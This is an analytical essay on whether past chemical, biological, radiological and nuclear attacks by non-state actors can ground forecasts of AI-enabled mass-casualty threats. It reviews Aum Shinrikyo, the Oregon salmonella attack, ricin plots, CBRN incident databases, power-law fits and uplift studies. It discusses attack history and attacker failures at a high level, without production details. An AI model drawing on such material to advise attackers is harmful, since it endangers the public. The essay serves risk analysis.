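# Are past CBRN attacks a sound basis for forecasting AI-enabled mass-casualty threats?

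## Which past attacks are used, and to forecast what?

States have built the large arsenals of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but cults, insurgent armies, terrorist cells and individuals have also tried to use such weapons, some hundreds of times in the last half century. Most of their attacks killed few people or none. AI developers, governments and security researchers want to know whether that will remain true once attackers can ask an AI system for help. They most fear a mass-casualty attack, one that kills or injures very many people. Nobody is known to have carried out a CBRN attack on that scale with AI, so forecasters turn to past attacks.

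Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult with tens of thousands of followers, comes up repeatedly in these arguments. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen, who reviewed its history in CTC Sentinel (2026), writes that it had hundreds of millions of dollars in donations and recruited scientists from among Japan's brightest. In the survey *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998, revised 2001), Carus concluded that Aum wanted to murder large numbers of people on its way to seizing control of Japan. In March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on Tokyo subway trains and killed 14 people. Its attempts to spread anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin harmed nobody, as far as Carus could establish.

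Analysts still dispute why Aum failed, and much of the wider disagreement depends on the answer. If the task itself was too hard for a group with money, laboratories and trained chemists, it is probably too hard for a lone attacker with a chatbot. But if Aum's people simply made mistakes that a good adviser would have caught, their failure should not reassure anyone about attackers who have AI, because AI companies are building roughly that kind of adviser.

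### Four quantities in one forecast

A forecaster who argues from Aum has placed it in a *reference class*, the set of past events that she takes as similar enough to a future event to forecast it. The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in that class, per year or per attempt. Base rates look like plain facts about the past, but the choice of class does a lot of the work, and "the risk of a CBRN attack" bundles several different numbers together. It helps to pull them apart:

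expected deaths per year = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is the number of serious attempts per year, successful or not. The success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the effect the attacker sought. Severity is the number of people killed or injured by a successful attack, though this formula counts only deaths. The fourth quantity is how much AI changes each of the other three. If AI doubled all three, expected deaths would rise eightfold. If it doubled the attempt rate by drawing in less skilled attackers, and the average success rate halved as a result, expected deaths would not change.

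Many forecasts instead estimate the chance of passing a threshold, such as the chance that at least one attack next year kills more than 10,000 or 100,000 people. These forecasts account for severity through the share of successful attacks that pass the threshold. Two forecasters who use different thresholds can therefore give very different numbers without disagreeing.

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) proposes a more formal version for biological attacks. Walsh describes each risk by a scenario, its probability and its consequence, and pairs every scenario with one in which the attacker has AI. AI raises the risk if it increases either the probability or the consequence and the other does not fall enough to offset the increase. Walsh warns that multiplying separate estimates of the two is a simplification, because they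 depend on each other. A more dangerous pathogen may be harder to get, which lowers the chance of success, and a more severe outbreak may provoke a stronger public-health response, which lowers the toll. Walsh's probability covers only the steps from idea to delivery for someone who is already trying, so it does not account for how many people try. Most people who want to kill strangers choose guns or vehicles.

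Past cases bear most directly on how often attacks are attempted. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, keeps a public list of CBRN events involving non-state actors. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder 2025) reports that the list holds 284 attacks or attempted attacks from 1990 to 2024, about eight a year. Of these, 28 used a biological agent, which is fewer than one a year. The list omits attempts that nobody detected, and few of the attackers on it were trying to kill thousands. Carus found at least two terrorist groups in the twentieth century that clearly wanted to kill on a large scale with biological agents. These were Aum and R.I.S.E., which hoped to kill most of the human race so that mankind could start over. An analyst could therefore start from a rate of about eight attempts a year or roughly two groups a century, depending on what she thinks AI might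 enable.

The success rate is harder to estimate from the record because it depends on what counts as success. Binder finds that 159 of the 284 attacks and attempts, or 56%, appear to have injured someone through the agent itself. If success means achieving what Aum's leaders wanted, no attack on the list succeeded. Both rates describe attackers who, for nearly all of the period, had no capable AI system to consult.

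The record of past attacks covers only the low end of severity. In *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, Tin, Granholm and colleagues (2021) counted 390 attacks between 1970 and 2018 that killed 930 people, an average of 2.4 deaths per attack. The combined toll is less than a tenth of what a single event would need to pass a threshold of 10,000 deaths. Forecasters concerned with events that large have to get their severity figures from another source.

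The old cases contain no direct evidence about the effect of AI. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article from early 2026, notes that AI-enabled bioattacks had not yet happened. Researchers instead try to measure *uplift*, the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI system compared with existing tools such as the internet. They typically give one group of volunteers a chatbot and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare the results.

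In one example, Walsh used data from an OpenAI study in which 100 people, half of them with a chatbot, wrote answers to five tasks that roughly matched the stages of a biological attack. Biosecurity experts scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 10. OpenAI's team found no statistically significant difference between the groups, and neither did a RAND team that ran a similar study. Walsh treated the accuracy scores as stand-ins for the probability of success at each stage, multiplied the five probabilities together in 10,000 simulated runs, and assumed a notional 100,000 deaths from a successful attack. This gave 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

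Those totals imply success rates of 0.5% and 1.7%. An improvement of about 28% at each of the five steps would produce the whole gap. Small differences at each step, which an experiment of this size may be unable to distinguish from chance, can therefore compound into a threefold change in risk. Walsh offers the calculation as an illustration and points out that writing a plan and executing it are different abilities. The calculation uses no past attacks, which shows how little a forecast of this kind needs to draw on history.

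### The cases that analysts cite

Most people who argue from past attacks have a short list in mind. Nonproliferation e-Learning's *Biological warfare and bioterrorism*, a teaching text, refers to six commonly identified incidents of bioterrorism. People debating AI also cite some chemical attacks and a few failed plots. The list below draws mainly on Bergen for the later cases and on Carus for the Oregon case. The Tokyo toll comes from Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026).

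| Date and place | Actor | Agent | Intent | Deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984, Oregon | Rajneeshees, a religious cult | Salmonella bacteria (biological) | Make residents too ill to vote in an election | No deaths; an estimated 751 ill, about 45 of them in hospital |
| 1994, Matsumoto | Aum Shinrikyo | Sarin (chemical) | Kill judges hearing a case against the cult | 8 deaths; several hundred injured |
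| 1995, Tokyo | Aum Shinrikyo | Sarin (chemical) | Mass killing, as part of the cult's wider aims | 14 deaths; more than 6,000 injured |
| 2001, United States | Bruce Ivins, according to the FBI; disputed | Anthrax bacteria, sent by post (biological) | Unsettled; letters went to journalists and members of Congress | 5 deaths; 17 others infected |
| 2006–07, Iraq | Al-Qaeda in Iraq | Chlorine in bombs (chemical) | Kill with gas as well as blast | Deaths from the blasts; none from chlorine, by a CIA officer's account |
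| 2015–17, Iraq and Syria | Islamic State | Mustard agent in bombs and rockets (chemical) | Use as a weapon of war | No settled total |
| 2003, United Kingdom | Kamel Bourgass, linked to al-Qaeda | Ricin (toxin) | Poisoning | None; no weapon used |
| 2018, Cologne | Sief Alla H., an Islamic State supporter | Ricin (toxin) | Poisoning | None; no weapon used |
| 2025, Gujarat | A doctor linked to Islamic State Khorasan | Ricin (toxin) | Poisoning | None; arrested before any attack |

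Casualty figures vary even for the best-documented case, the Tokyo attack. The death counts are close, with Bergen giving 13 and Jiji Press 14, but the injury counts differ widely. Tin and colleagues give 5,500 non-fatal injuries, Jiji Press gives more than 6,000, and Transformer mentions 50 people severely injured by the gas. An analyst who counts all casualties can therefore base a severity estimate on a number about a hundred times larger than one who counts only deaths and severe injuries.

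The FBI concluded that Ivins, a US government researcher with access to secure laboratories, was solely responsible for the anthrax letters. He died in 2008 without standing trial, and critics still dispute the attribution. If the FBI is right, the deadliest biological attack in modern US history came from an expert insider, so it is very weak evidence of what a novice could do. If the FBI is wrong, nobody knows what skills or facilities the sender had, so the case can't be put in any class defined by skill. Forecasters often use the case without mentioning this uncertainty.

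In Iraq, the difficulty is separating the harm done by the chlorine from the harm done by the explosions. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the chlorine bombers, told Bergen that people were dying in the explosions and that "nobody is dying from chlorine". An analyst who attributes every death in those attacks to chemical weapons would estimate a much higher severity than one who counts only deaths from poisoning.

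Islamic State's mustard programme is perhaps the strongest case after Aum for the view that these weapons are hard to make well. The group had about 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled more people than live in New York City. Yet Bergen reports that its mustard agent was relatively dilute, weaker than the agent armies used in the First World War.

Three cases on a list of nine are ricin plots, in which nobody was poisoned, and their category depends on the author. Bergen treats ricin as a chemical weapon, whereas Binder counts toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms, as biological agents.

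Intent varies just as much. The Rajneeshees wanted to make people ill without killing anyone, and their attack worked rather well. Aum's Matsumoto attack targeted a few particular people. Counting all nine rows as failed attempts at mass killing would make mass killing look harder than these cases can show.

### What the databases count

Nine famous cases are a poor sample. In *Pick Your POICN*, Binder and Ackerman (2019) attributed the shortage of systematic work on CBRN terrorism partly to the lack of a comprehensive database, and introduced one with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. According to START's *Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) database* page, it covers ideologically motivated attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots". The event database START now uses is its successor. When START explained why it built new databases, it criticised most older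 ones for treating all sources as equally reliable and making little effort to check that an event had occurred.

START also runs the Global Terrorism Database, which covers all kinds of terrorism and is the source of Tin and colleagues' count. Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database* gives the database's definition of a terrorist attack as the threat or use of violence by a non-state actor to reach a political, economic, religious or social goal through intimidation or coercion. START explains that the database includes failed attacks but not plots that police foil before anyone attempts the attack, so it leaves out the plotting that POICN's compilers looked for.

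Carus covered only biological agents but included more kinds of cases. He searched open sources for every twentieth-century case in which someone allegedly used, acquired, threatened to use or showed interest in a biological agent, and he counted criminals and covert state operations as well as terrorists.

| Dataset | Period | What it covers | Cases | Attacks or attempts | Biological attacks or attempts |
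|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carus, confirmed non-state cases | 1900–2000 | Biological agents only; any motive; threats and hoaxes included | 180 | 21 | 21 |
| START event database, successor to POICN | 1990–2024 | All CBRN; ideological motive; plots included | 593 | 284 | 28 |
| START criminal database | Mainly 2014–2023 | All CBRN; criminal motive; plots included | 71 | 48 | 9 |
| Global Terrorism Database, as Tin and colleagues counted it | 1970–2018 | All CBRN; terrorism only; no plots | 390 | 390 | 31 |

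In the biological column, the three larger sets each have between 21 and 31 attacks, but the agreement is mostly accidental. Criminals account for 16 of Carus's 21 attacks, while 20 of the 31 counted by Tin and colleagues involved anthrax or suspected anthrax. Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history. She sensibly concluded that so few cases make it very hard to say whether lack of knowledge is what stops people.

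How far can a base rate move when only the definition changes? Carus's terrorist cases give a good demonstration. He looked into 54 cases in which a terrorist group allegedly had an interest in biological agents and could substantiate 27. In 8 of those the group apparently acquired an agent, in 5 it used one or tried to, and in 1, the Rajneeshee attack, the agent is known to have harmed people. So the share of terrorist biological cases that hurt anyone is:

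- about 2% of alleged cases
- about 4% of confirmed cases
- 12.5% of cases in which the group got hold of an agent
- 20% of cases in which it tried to use one

Which of these four rates is right depends on the group the forecaster starts from. A forecaster who starts from people who express an interest needs the second. One who starts from people who already have a pathogen needs the third, and if she uses the second by mistake, her estimate will be a third of what it should be. All four rates are also very fragile, because the numerator contains only one harmful case.

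If the outcome is death rather than harm, every one of these rates drops to zero. That zero depends on leaving out an unconfirmed claim about the Polish resistance in the Second World War, one of the five groups that used biological agents. A Polish official claimed that it killed 200 Germans with them. If that were true, the resistance killed far more people than any biological attack in the table of famous cases, and analysts would have to decide whether an underground movement fighting an occupying army belongs in the same class as modern terrorists.

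Motive is the other big lever. START's main event database leaves out attacks that were purely criminal, and Binder's team came to see how much this excludes. Its prototype criminal database holds only 71 events, but they caused 64 deaths and at least 3,180 injuries, against 546 known deaths and at least 5,845 injuries for the 593 events in the main one. In a separate file on individual attackers, Binder found 12 people acting alone who each killed five or more, 203 people in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. An analyst who wants to know how many people a lone actor can kill, and who looks only at ideological attacks, will miss every one of them. (The criminal averages probably run high, since the team added some older events because they were noteworthy.)

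At least 122 of the 284 attacks in START's event database, or 43%, took place in or near an active insurgency. Binder thinks researchers have done harm by lumping insurgents together with terrorists, and for forecasts about AI he seems right. An insurgent army that fills bombs with chlorine has territory, vehicles and time, which someone working alone with a chatbot lacks. But if an analyst drops the insurgencies to get a better match, at most 162 attacks remain, and those still mix Aum's sarin with 22 attacks by anti-abortion extremists.

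Casualty totals also differ between datasets. Tin and colleagues report 930 deaths and 14,167 injuries since 1970, far above Binder's figures. The extra two decades explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that Binder counts only people known to have died from the agent itself, which would exclude those killed by the blast of the chlorine bombs. Missing information must also contribute, since Binder could not establish the number of deaths in 28 attacks or injuries in 38. His minimum of 5,845 injuries for 35 years of attacks worldwide is lower than the figure Jiji Press gives for Tokyo alone. Averages from these datasets can support little more than order-of-magnitude estimates.

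### Four kinds of weapon, four different records

Past CBRN attacks were mostly chemical. Tin and colleagues count 390 attacks and 930 deaths, and chemicals account for 347 of the attacks and 921 of the deaths. Any base rate for CBRN as a whole is therefore very nearly a base rate for chemicals, and it would be a mistake to use it in a forecast about engineered viruses.

The 31 biological attacks caused 9 deaths and 806 injuries. The contamination of salad bars in Oregon made an estimated 751 people ill, which is equivalent to more than 90% of the injury total. Most of the evidence on the severity of biological terrorism since 1970 therefore comes from that outbreak and one set of anthrax letters.

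Pathogens also differ from chemicals such as sarin, which can only poison the people they reach, because pathogens reproduce and some pass from person to person. The eventual toll of an outbreak therefore need not depend much on how much the attacker made. However, about half of the biological events in START's database involved a toxin, which does not reproduce, and every biological attack or attempt listed since 2011 has used one. A forecaster estimating how likely an AI-assisted attacker is to start an epidemic will find many ricin cases but almost no comparable ones.

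Radiological attacks, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, have been even rarer and less harmful. Tin and colleagues found 12, with no deaths or injuries. Ten involved monazite, a weakly radioactive mineral. Binder dates the most recent attack or attempt to 2009.

No non-state actor has ever carried out a nuclear attack. The nuclear entries in START's database, about 3% of all events, are attempts to acquire material. Al-Qaeda's best-known effort went little further than a conversation before the attacks of September 2001, in which Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani nuclear scientist that he had fissile material and the scientist showed him a sketch of a bomb. Bergen thinks bin Laden's claim was almost certainly false and that the group had probably bought radioactive waste. This record can only give a success rate of zero, and would do so whether the true chance of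 success per serious attempt were one in a hundred or one in a million.

### Three ways to read the record

Some analysts take the record of past attacks as proof of high barriers. Nonproliferation e-Learning's text, for instance, describes a crude, small attack as likely and a sophisticated one with mass fatalities as a low risk. On this view, AI would have to remove several obstacles at once to change that assessment.

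Others think the record is misleading because it mostly shows what unskilled people managed without help. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who fears that renting a powerful AI will give intelligence to people who are malicious but otherwise average. Bergen takes a similar view, accepting that the barriers were high in the past but doubting that they will stay high.

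A third approach uses past attacks for only part of the forecast. Forecasters may estimate the attempt rate from past cases, with some correction for those missing from the databases, and use experiments and models to estimate the success rate, the severity and the effect of AI.

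## How much can so few cases show about frequency and scale?

As far as anyone knows, no non-state attacker has killed 10,000 people with a CBRN weapon in the last 50 years. This record excludes some forecasts. Suppose that every year carries the same chance p of such an attack, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance of 50 years in a row without one is then (1 − p)^50. If p were 20%, that chance would be about 1 in 70,000, so a rate of 20% is not credible.

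Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the rate that would give only a 5% chance of seeing no such attack over the whole period. For 50 years without one, that rate is 5.8% a year. A shortcut called the *rule of three*, which divides 3 by the number of tries in which something has not happened, gives nearly the same answer: 3/50, or 6%. At the conventional 95% level, the record is therefore compatible with a rate as high as one such attack about every 17 years.

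To go from an upper bound to a best estimate, a forecaster needs a *prior*, a statement of what she believed before she looked at the data. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for people who want to assume little, works here as if she had seen half an event before the 50 years began. Half an event in 50 years gives an average estimate of 1% a year. An older rule, in a footnote to *Rare Events* (2009) by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, gives 1 in 52, or 1.9%. Two reasonable priors therefore give estimates that differ by about a factor of two on the same data. Even with the Jeffreys prior, the 90% range runs from about 0.004% to 3.8% a year, so the average of 1% is a rather poor summary.

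Two rates inside that range are 0.15% and 1% a year, the central estimates in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) for the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker before and after a large advance in AI. The chance of 50 years without such an epidemic is 93% at the lower rate and 61% at the higher one. After 50 such years, someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should favour the lower one by about three to two, and it would take roughly 350 such years to favour it by twenty to one. Waiting to see what AI does would not help much either, because even if it raised the rate to 1% tomorrow, there would still be a 90% chance of no such epidemic in the next ten years.

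Even if we count attempts instead of years, we learn very little about how often a serious attempt would succeed, which is the rate that matters most for judging AI-enabled threats. None of the 284 attacks and attempts on START's list killed 10,000 people, so the rule of three puts the success rate below about 1% per attempt. But most of those attackers had smaller aims, and the two groups that clearly wanted mass killing with biological agents, Aum and R.I.S.E., both failed. Two failures in two tries are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%, because a method that works 78% of the time would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time.

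### Learning from smaller attacks

Forecasters who lack data on large events can try to learn from small ones, as seismologists routinely do. According to JASON's study, earthquakes in southern California that are one point higher on the Richter scale occur about a tenth as often, and planners use such patterns to estimate the risk of a very large earthquake.

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, looked for a similar pattern in terrorism. In a database of more than 28,000 attacks since 1968, 9,101 of them deadly, they found that the death tolls of the larger attacks follow a *power law*. In a power law, every tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor, whether the step is from 10 deaths to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as their real heights, Clauset and colleagues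 calculate, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A power law is one kind of *heavy tail*, a distribution in which rare, very large events account for much of the total harm.

They fitted the curve by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable, and they fitted it only to attacks with at least 12 deaths, where the regular pattern begins. The exponent, α, came out at 2.38. Above the starting point x_min, the formula is:

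share of attacks that kill at least x = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

The exponent α describes the density, meaning how fast attacks of exactly a given size become rarer. Threshold forecasts need the share of attacks of that size or more, which falls with the exponent α − 1, and it is easy to forget to subtract the 1. JASON states in its main text that attacks ten times larger are about 240 times less likely (10^2.38), which is right for exact sizes. Attacks that pass a threshold ten times higher are only about 24 times rarer (10^1.38), and JASON uses the correct formula for them in its appendix.

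Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, calculated how likely an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 had been. Their data covered 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, 994 of which killed at least ten people. If death tolls follow a power law with an exponent of 2.4, about one in 2,600 attacks that kill at least ten people should kill 2,749 or more, the toll they use for New York. Among 994 such attacks, the chance of at least one that deadly is about 32%.

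Their full method also accounts for chance variation in the data. They removed 9/11, drew 10,000 random resamples of the remaining attacks, refitted the curve to each and averaged the results, which gave an estimate of 30%, with a 90% interval from 20% to 41%. When they also let the starting point of the tail vary, the estimate rose to 35% and the interval widened to 18% to 67%. On the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, the same method gave 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%.

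Other curves also fit. A log-normal curve, which falls faster than a power law at the far end, gave an estimate of 11%, and a stretched exponential gave 19%. Clauset and colleagues rejected the log-normal in 2007, but Clauset and Woodard, who fitted it only to attacks with ten or more deaths, could not tell it apart from a power law. The choice of curve changes the estimate threefold at 2,749 deaths and would change it more at 100,000, where there is no data to show which curve fits best.

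These results all support Clauset and Woodard's main conclusion, that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier. They are much less useful as a guide to still larger attacks. As the table shows, a small change in the exponent makes a big difference when extrapolating from 10 deaths to 10,000. The waiting times use the rate in Clauset and Woodard's data, about 25 attacks a year that kill ten or more people, and cover all kinds of terrorism.

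| Density exponent | Share of attacks killing at least 10 that kill at least 10,000 | Average wait for one attack killing at least 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.006% | about 640 years |
| 2.2 | 0.025% | about 160 years |
| 2.0 | 0.1% | about 40 years |

An exponent of 2.0 is plausible. Clauset and colleagues found that the exponent was around 2 for the first 30 years of their data and around 2.5 after 1998, when the database began to include many more domestic attacks. They suspect that the omission of domestic attacks had made large events look too common in the earlier data. If so, a change in record-keeping shifted the exponent by more than the full range in the table.

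Mohtadi and Murshid (2009), in *The Risk of Catastrophic Terrorism*, instead applied extreme value methods to roughly 26,000 observations from almost the same period. They concluded that a credible worst case would involve about 5,000 to 10,000 deaths. The power law has no worst case, so the two approaches would give quite different estimates of the risk of an attack that kills 100,000 people.

### Nineteen chemical and biological attacks

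When Clauset and colleagues split their data by weapon, they had only 19 chemical or biological attacks that had hurt anyone, 0.2% of the total. Counting deaths and injuries together, they fitted an extremely heavy tail, with an exponent of 1.5, against 2.5 for explosives. Taken literally, an exponent of 1.5 means that 1 in 100 harmful chemical or biological attacks would cause at least 10,000 casualties. But the standard error is 0.2, and moving the exponent by that much changes the estimate to about 1 in 630 in one direction and 1 in 16 in the other.

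Even that range implies more precision than the data support. The database records about 5,200 casualties across the 19 attacks, 5,012 of them from the sarin attack in Tokyo. Clauset and colleagues warn that the sample is sparse and that the Tokyo figure is erroneously high. Forecasts should not use an exponent that depends so heavily on one disputed injury count.

Clauset and Woodard looked at deaths instead. They estimated a 2.3% chance that at least one chemical or biological attack would have killed 2,749 or more people over the 40 years, with a 90% interval from zero to 8.5%. The figure for explosives was 37%. They explain that death tolls from chemical and biological attacks have a heavier tail, so very large attacks are possible, but attacks of every size have been so rare that one this deadly was still less likely than with explosives.

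The fitted curve's 2.3% works out at about 0.06% a year. The calculation from 50 quiet years gave an average of 1% a year, for a higher threshold and a broader set of weapons. The curve's figure is much lower because it uses every small attack as evidence about large ones, whereas the other calculation leaves small attacks out. A forecaster who doubts that small attacks are evidence about large ones has no reason to prefer the lower figure.

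### Why a small sample looks too safe

Heavy tails also distort averages. If a type of attack kills 10 people 999 times out of 1,000 and 100,000 people the other time, the true average is about 110 deaths. An analyst with 50 cases has a 95% chance of seeing only small attacks and reporting an average of 10. Occasionally, an analyst's cases will include a large attack, and the reported average will be 2,000 or more. These errors would cancel out across many possible histories, but we have only one, and it will probably contain only small attacks.

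Power laws behave in the same way. Among attacks that kill at least ten people, an exponent of 2.4 implies an average of 35 deaths, and attacks with 10,000 or more deaths account for about 6% of the deaths but only 0.006% of the attacks. With an exponent of 2.2, the average rises to 60 and the share of deaths from those largest attacks rises to 25%. At 2.0 or below, there is no finite average, and the sample average tends to keep rising as more attacks are recorded.

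The 19 chemical and biological attacks average 274 casualties each with Tokyo included and 11 without it. Tin and colleagues' count implies an average of 2.4 deaths per CBRN attack. That is a fair description of the past, but it is probably a poor estimate of expected deaths from future attacks, because a single event can change the average so much.

### Bombs, poisons and contagious agents

Explosives and firearms account for 87% of the attacks that Clauset and colleagues analysed. A bomb's toll depends mostly on how many people are near it, and data on bombings, however plentiful, can't help estimate how far a contagious pathogen would spread. There is little reason to expect a curve fitted to bombs, or even to poisons, to describe an engineered virus.

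JASON raised a general version of this objection. The single smooth curve for terrorism must be a mixture of different curves for different kinds of attack. A kind so rare that it has never happened doesn't affect the fit, but it may still be more likely than the curve implies. JASON had nuclear terrorism in mind, but the argument applies equally to a deliberately started epidemic.

Nobody has settled why the severity of terrorist attacks follows a power law. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes two proposals. In one, states and terrorists compete over which planned attacks are carried out, and larger ones are much less likely to go ahead. In the other, terrorist cells merge and break up until their sizes follow a power law, and attack severity is assumed to follow one too. Neither mechanism involves an agent that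 keeps spreading after the attack.

Extrapolating from smaller events can also overestimate how often very large ones occur. JASON points out that an earthquake can release only so much energy, so the seismologists' curve must fail above some magnitude. Chemical attacks presumably have a limit too, since a given quantity of poison can reach only so many people.

Defenders of extrapolation can grant most of this and ask what the critics would do instead. An expert who calls a biological attack with 100,000 deaths "very unlikely" is also extrapolating, but without an exponent that others can check. JASON's own terrorism model had three free parameters, and JASON used it as an exercise in examining a forecast's assumptions. This is a good argument for doing the calculation, but a weak one for believing the result when the data include no attacks of the kind being forecast. The curve at least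 describes the right kind of event for chemical attacks, while estimates of severity for contagious agents have to come from other sources, such as epidemic models or natural pandemics.

### Will the future resemble the past?

Every calculation so far has assumed *stationarity*, which means that the process behind past events stays the same in the forecast period. Two forecasts of another attack on the scale of 9/11 show how much this assumption can matter. JASON used the average rate since 1968, about 240 deadly attacks a year, and got a 7% chance over the following decade. Clauset and Woodard's "status quo" scenario for 2012 to 2021 used about 2,000 a year, roughly the 2007 level, and their power-law model gave 46%. JASON's formula gives 43% at that higher rate, so the two teams hardly disagreed about the curve. Nearly all of the gap comes from whether they assumed the long-run average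 rate of attacks or a more recent one.

The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8%. Clauset and Woodard also note that the power-law pattern lasted through 40 years of large changes in the international system, including the spread of suicide attacks and the demise of many terrorist groups. This is the best evidence that the pattern might survive another disruption. But it comes almost entirely from attacks with guns and bombs, and nothing in those 40 years gave ordinary attackers a new kind of weapon.

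Clauset and Woodard qualify the assumption by saying that technology and geopolitics change and probably affect severity, and that their estimates hold only for the level of prevention that existed at the time. In an *Editorial* for the journal that published the paper, Paddock (2013) reports that discussants went further and questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent and identically distributed, that is, whether each one is a separate draw from the same distribution.

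The worry about AI is that it will change who can attack and how well, which would violate the assumption of stationarity. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest form of insurers' standard model of catastrophic loss, the compound Poisson process, in which events arrive at a constant average rate and each causes a loss drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If AI encourages more people to try, the rate changes. If it helps them make something deadlier, the distribution of losses changes. And if many attackers get the same advice from the same system, their attempts are no longer independent. The paper calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem".

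AI could also undermine the proposed explanations of the power law. For instance, if an attack's severity depends on the size of the cell, an AI system that lets three people do the work of thirty would break the relationship between size and severity that produced the power law.

If AI systems had been good enough to matter for only the last two years, only two of the 50 quiet years would count as direct evidence about the new situation, and the 95% upper bound in the zero-event calculation would rise from 6% a year to 78%. Hardly anyone believes the rate is close to 78%, but that judgement comes almost entirely from views about attackers and technology rather than from the two quiet years. The older years can still serve as a baseline, but the forecaster then needs a separate estimate of how much AI changes the rate, which past attacks cannot supply.

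### Can anyone check such a forecast?

The US Department of Defense had asked JASON whether scientific models could accurately anticipate terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction. JASON answered that nobody had documented a credible way to do so. Its main reason was that analysts cannot validate a model of events that have not occurred, and "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". For example, neither ten years without an attack nor an attack next month would refute a forecast that the chance of an attack is 1% a year.

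JASON was most critical of attempts to predict particular attacks. It was more willing to accept estimates of long-run risk, like those for earthquakes, if they met certain conditions. The model should predict small events that are common enough for others to test it, and should state explicitly how the frequency of small events relates to that of large ones. Its users should also think hard about whether the large events come from the same distribution as the small ones. The terrorism power law meets these conditions fairly well for bombings. A model of AI-assisted epidemics fails the first condition, since there are no small AI-assisted epidemics to test it on.

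Some people had urged the government to relax the normal rules of scientific testing because the threat was so pressing. JASON called that advice misguided and compared the problem to curing cancer, where progress comes in many small steps that others can check. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, still lists validation among the open questions. It adds that the risk methods of the nuclear and aerospace industries assume that engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, an assumption that suits general-purpose AI poorly.

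JASON recommended that modellers work on smaller, testable pieces of the problem. A forecaster can find out within a few years whether recorded attempts still number about eight a year, or whether a chatbot helps volunteers with a particular task. She can't check an estimate of the yearly chance of 10,000 deaths built from such pieces, but she can find out which pieces are wrong.

For bioterrorism, JASON also suggested looking for a middle ground between common minor events and a catastrophe that has never happened. Analysts would collect data on hoaxes, expressions of intent and acquisitions of restricted materials, and see whether these rise and fall with failed attempts and small successful attacks. JASON saw this as difficult too, because terrorist groups may conceal their activities or exaggerate them to impress their enemies and their own members.

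## Which attempts are missing from the record?

People who plan a mass killing hide it, governments classify what they learn about such plans, and doctors can mistake a poisoning for an accident. A database of past attacks can hold only the attempts that somebody noticed, recognised and made public. Carus describes even his own inventory of biological cases as clearly incomplete.

A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to occur, be detected, be recorded or be cited. Several selection effects affect the CBRN record. They don't all bias a forecast in the same direction, and some matter only if AI helps attackers in a particular way.

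### Attacks that nobody recognised

In September and October 1984, 751 people who had eaten or worked at restaurants in The Dalles, Oregon, fell ill with salmonella. Investigators tested the town's two water systems and found nothing. They interviewed almost all of the 325 food handlers at ten restaurants twice. Jim Weaver, the local congressman, complained in a speech reproduced in Cult Education Institute's *The town that was poisoned* that most of the health authorities still thought the food handlers were somehow responsible, though nobody could say how. The federal Centers for Disease Control also blamed unsanitary food handlers, according to Food Safety News.

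About four months after the outbreak, Weaver told the House of Representatives that the Rajneeshees had sprinkled salmonella on the salad bars. Criminal investigators later proved him right. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination*, a medical account of the attack, was published in 1997, 13 years after the event.

Health authorities investigated this successful attack closely and still got its cause wrong at first. If their first explanation had stood, Carus would have counted no confirmed cases of terrorists harming anyone with a biological agent, instead of one.

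Aum's biological attacks took longer to discover. In 1990 the cult sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that no one seems to have fallen ill and the authorities noticed nothing.

In the summer of 1993 the cult tried again with anthrax bacteria, from the roof of its building in Kameido, a district of Tokyo. This time the neighbours noticed the smell. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) describes what followed. Residents lodged 118 complaints in a single day. Officials asked to inspect the building, but the cult refused. The officials collected samples of a dark fluid that had run down the outside wall and put them in a refrigerator, but they treated the matter as a nuisance,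 and nobody tested the fluid or the residents for anthrax.

The incident was "largely forgotten" until the police investigated Aum after the Tokyo sarin attack of March 1995. In May 1996, at the arraignment of the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, the public learned what the mist had been. A laboratory received the only remaining sample in November 1999. That year, researchers telephoned 39 medical facilities near the building to ask about suspicious illnesses six years earlier, and none of the doctors had seen any.

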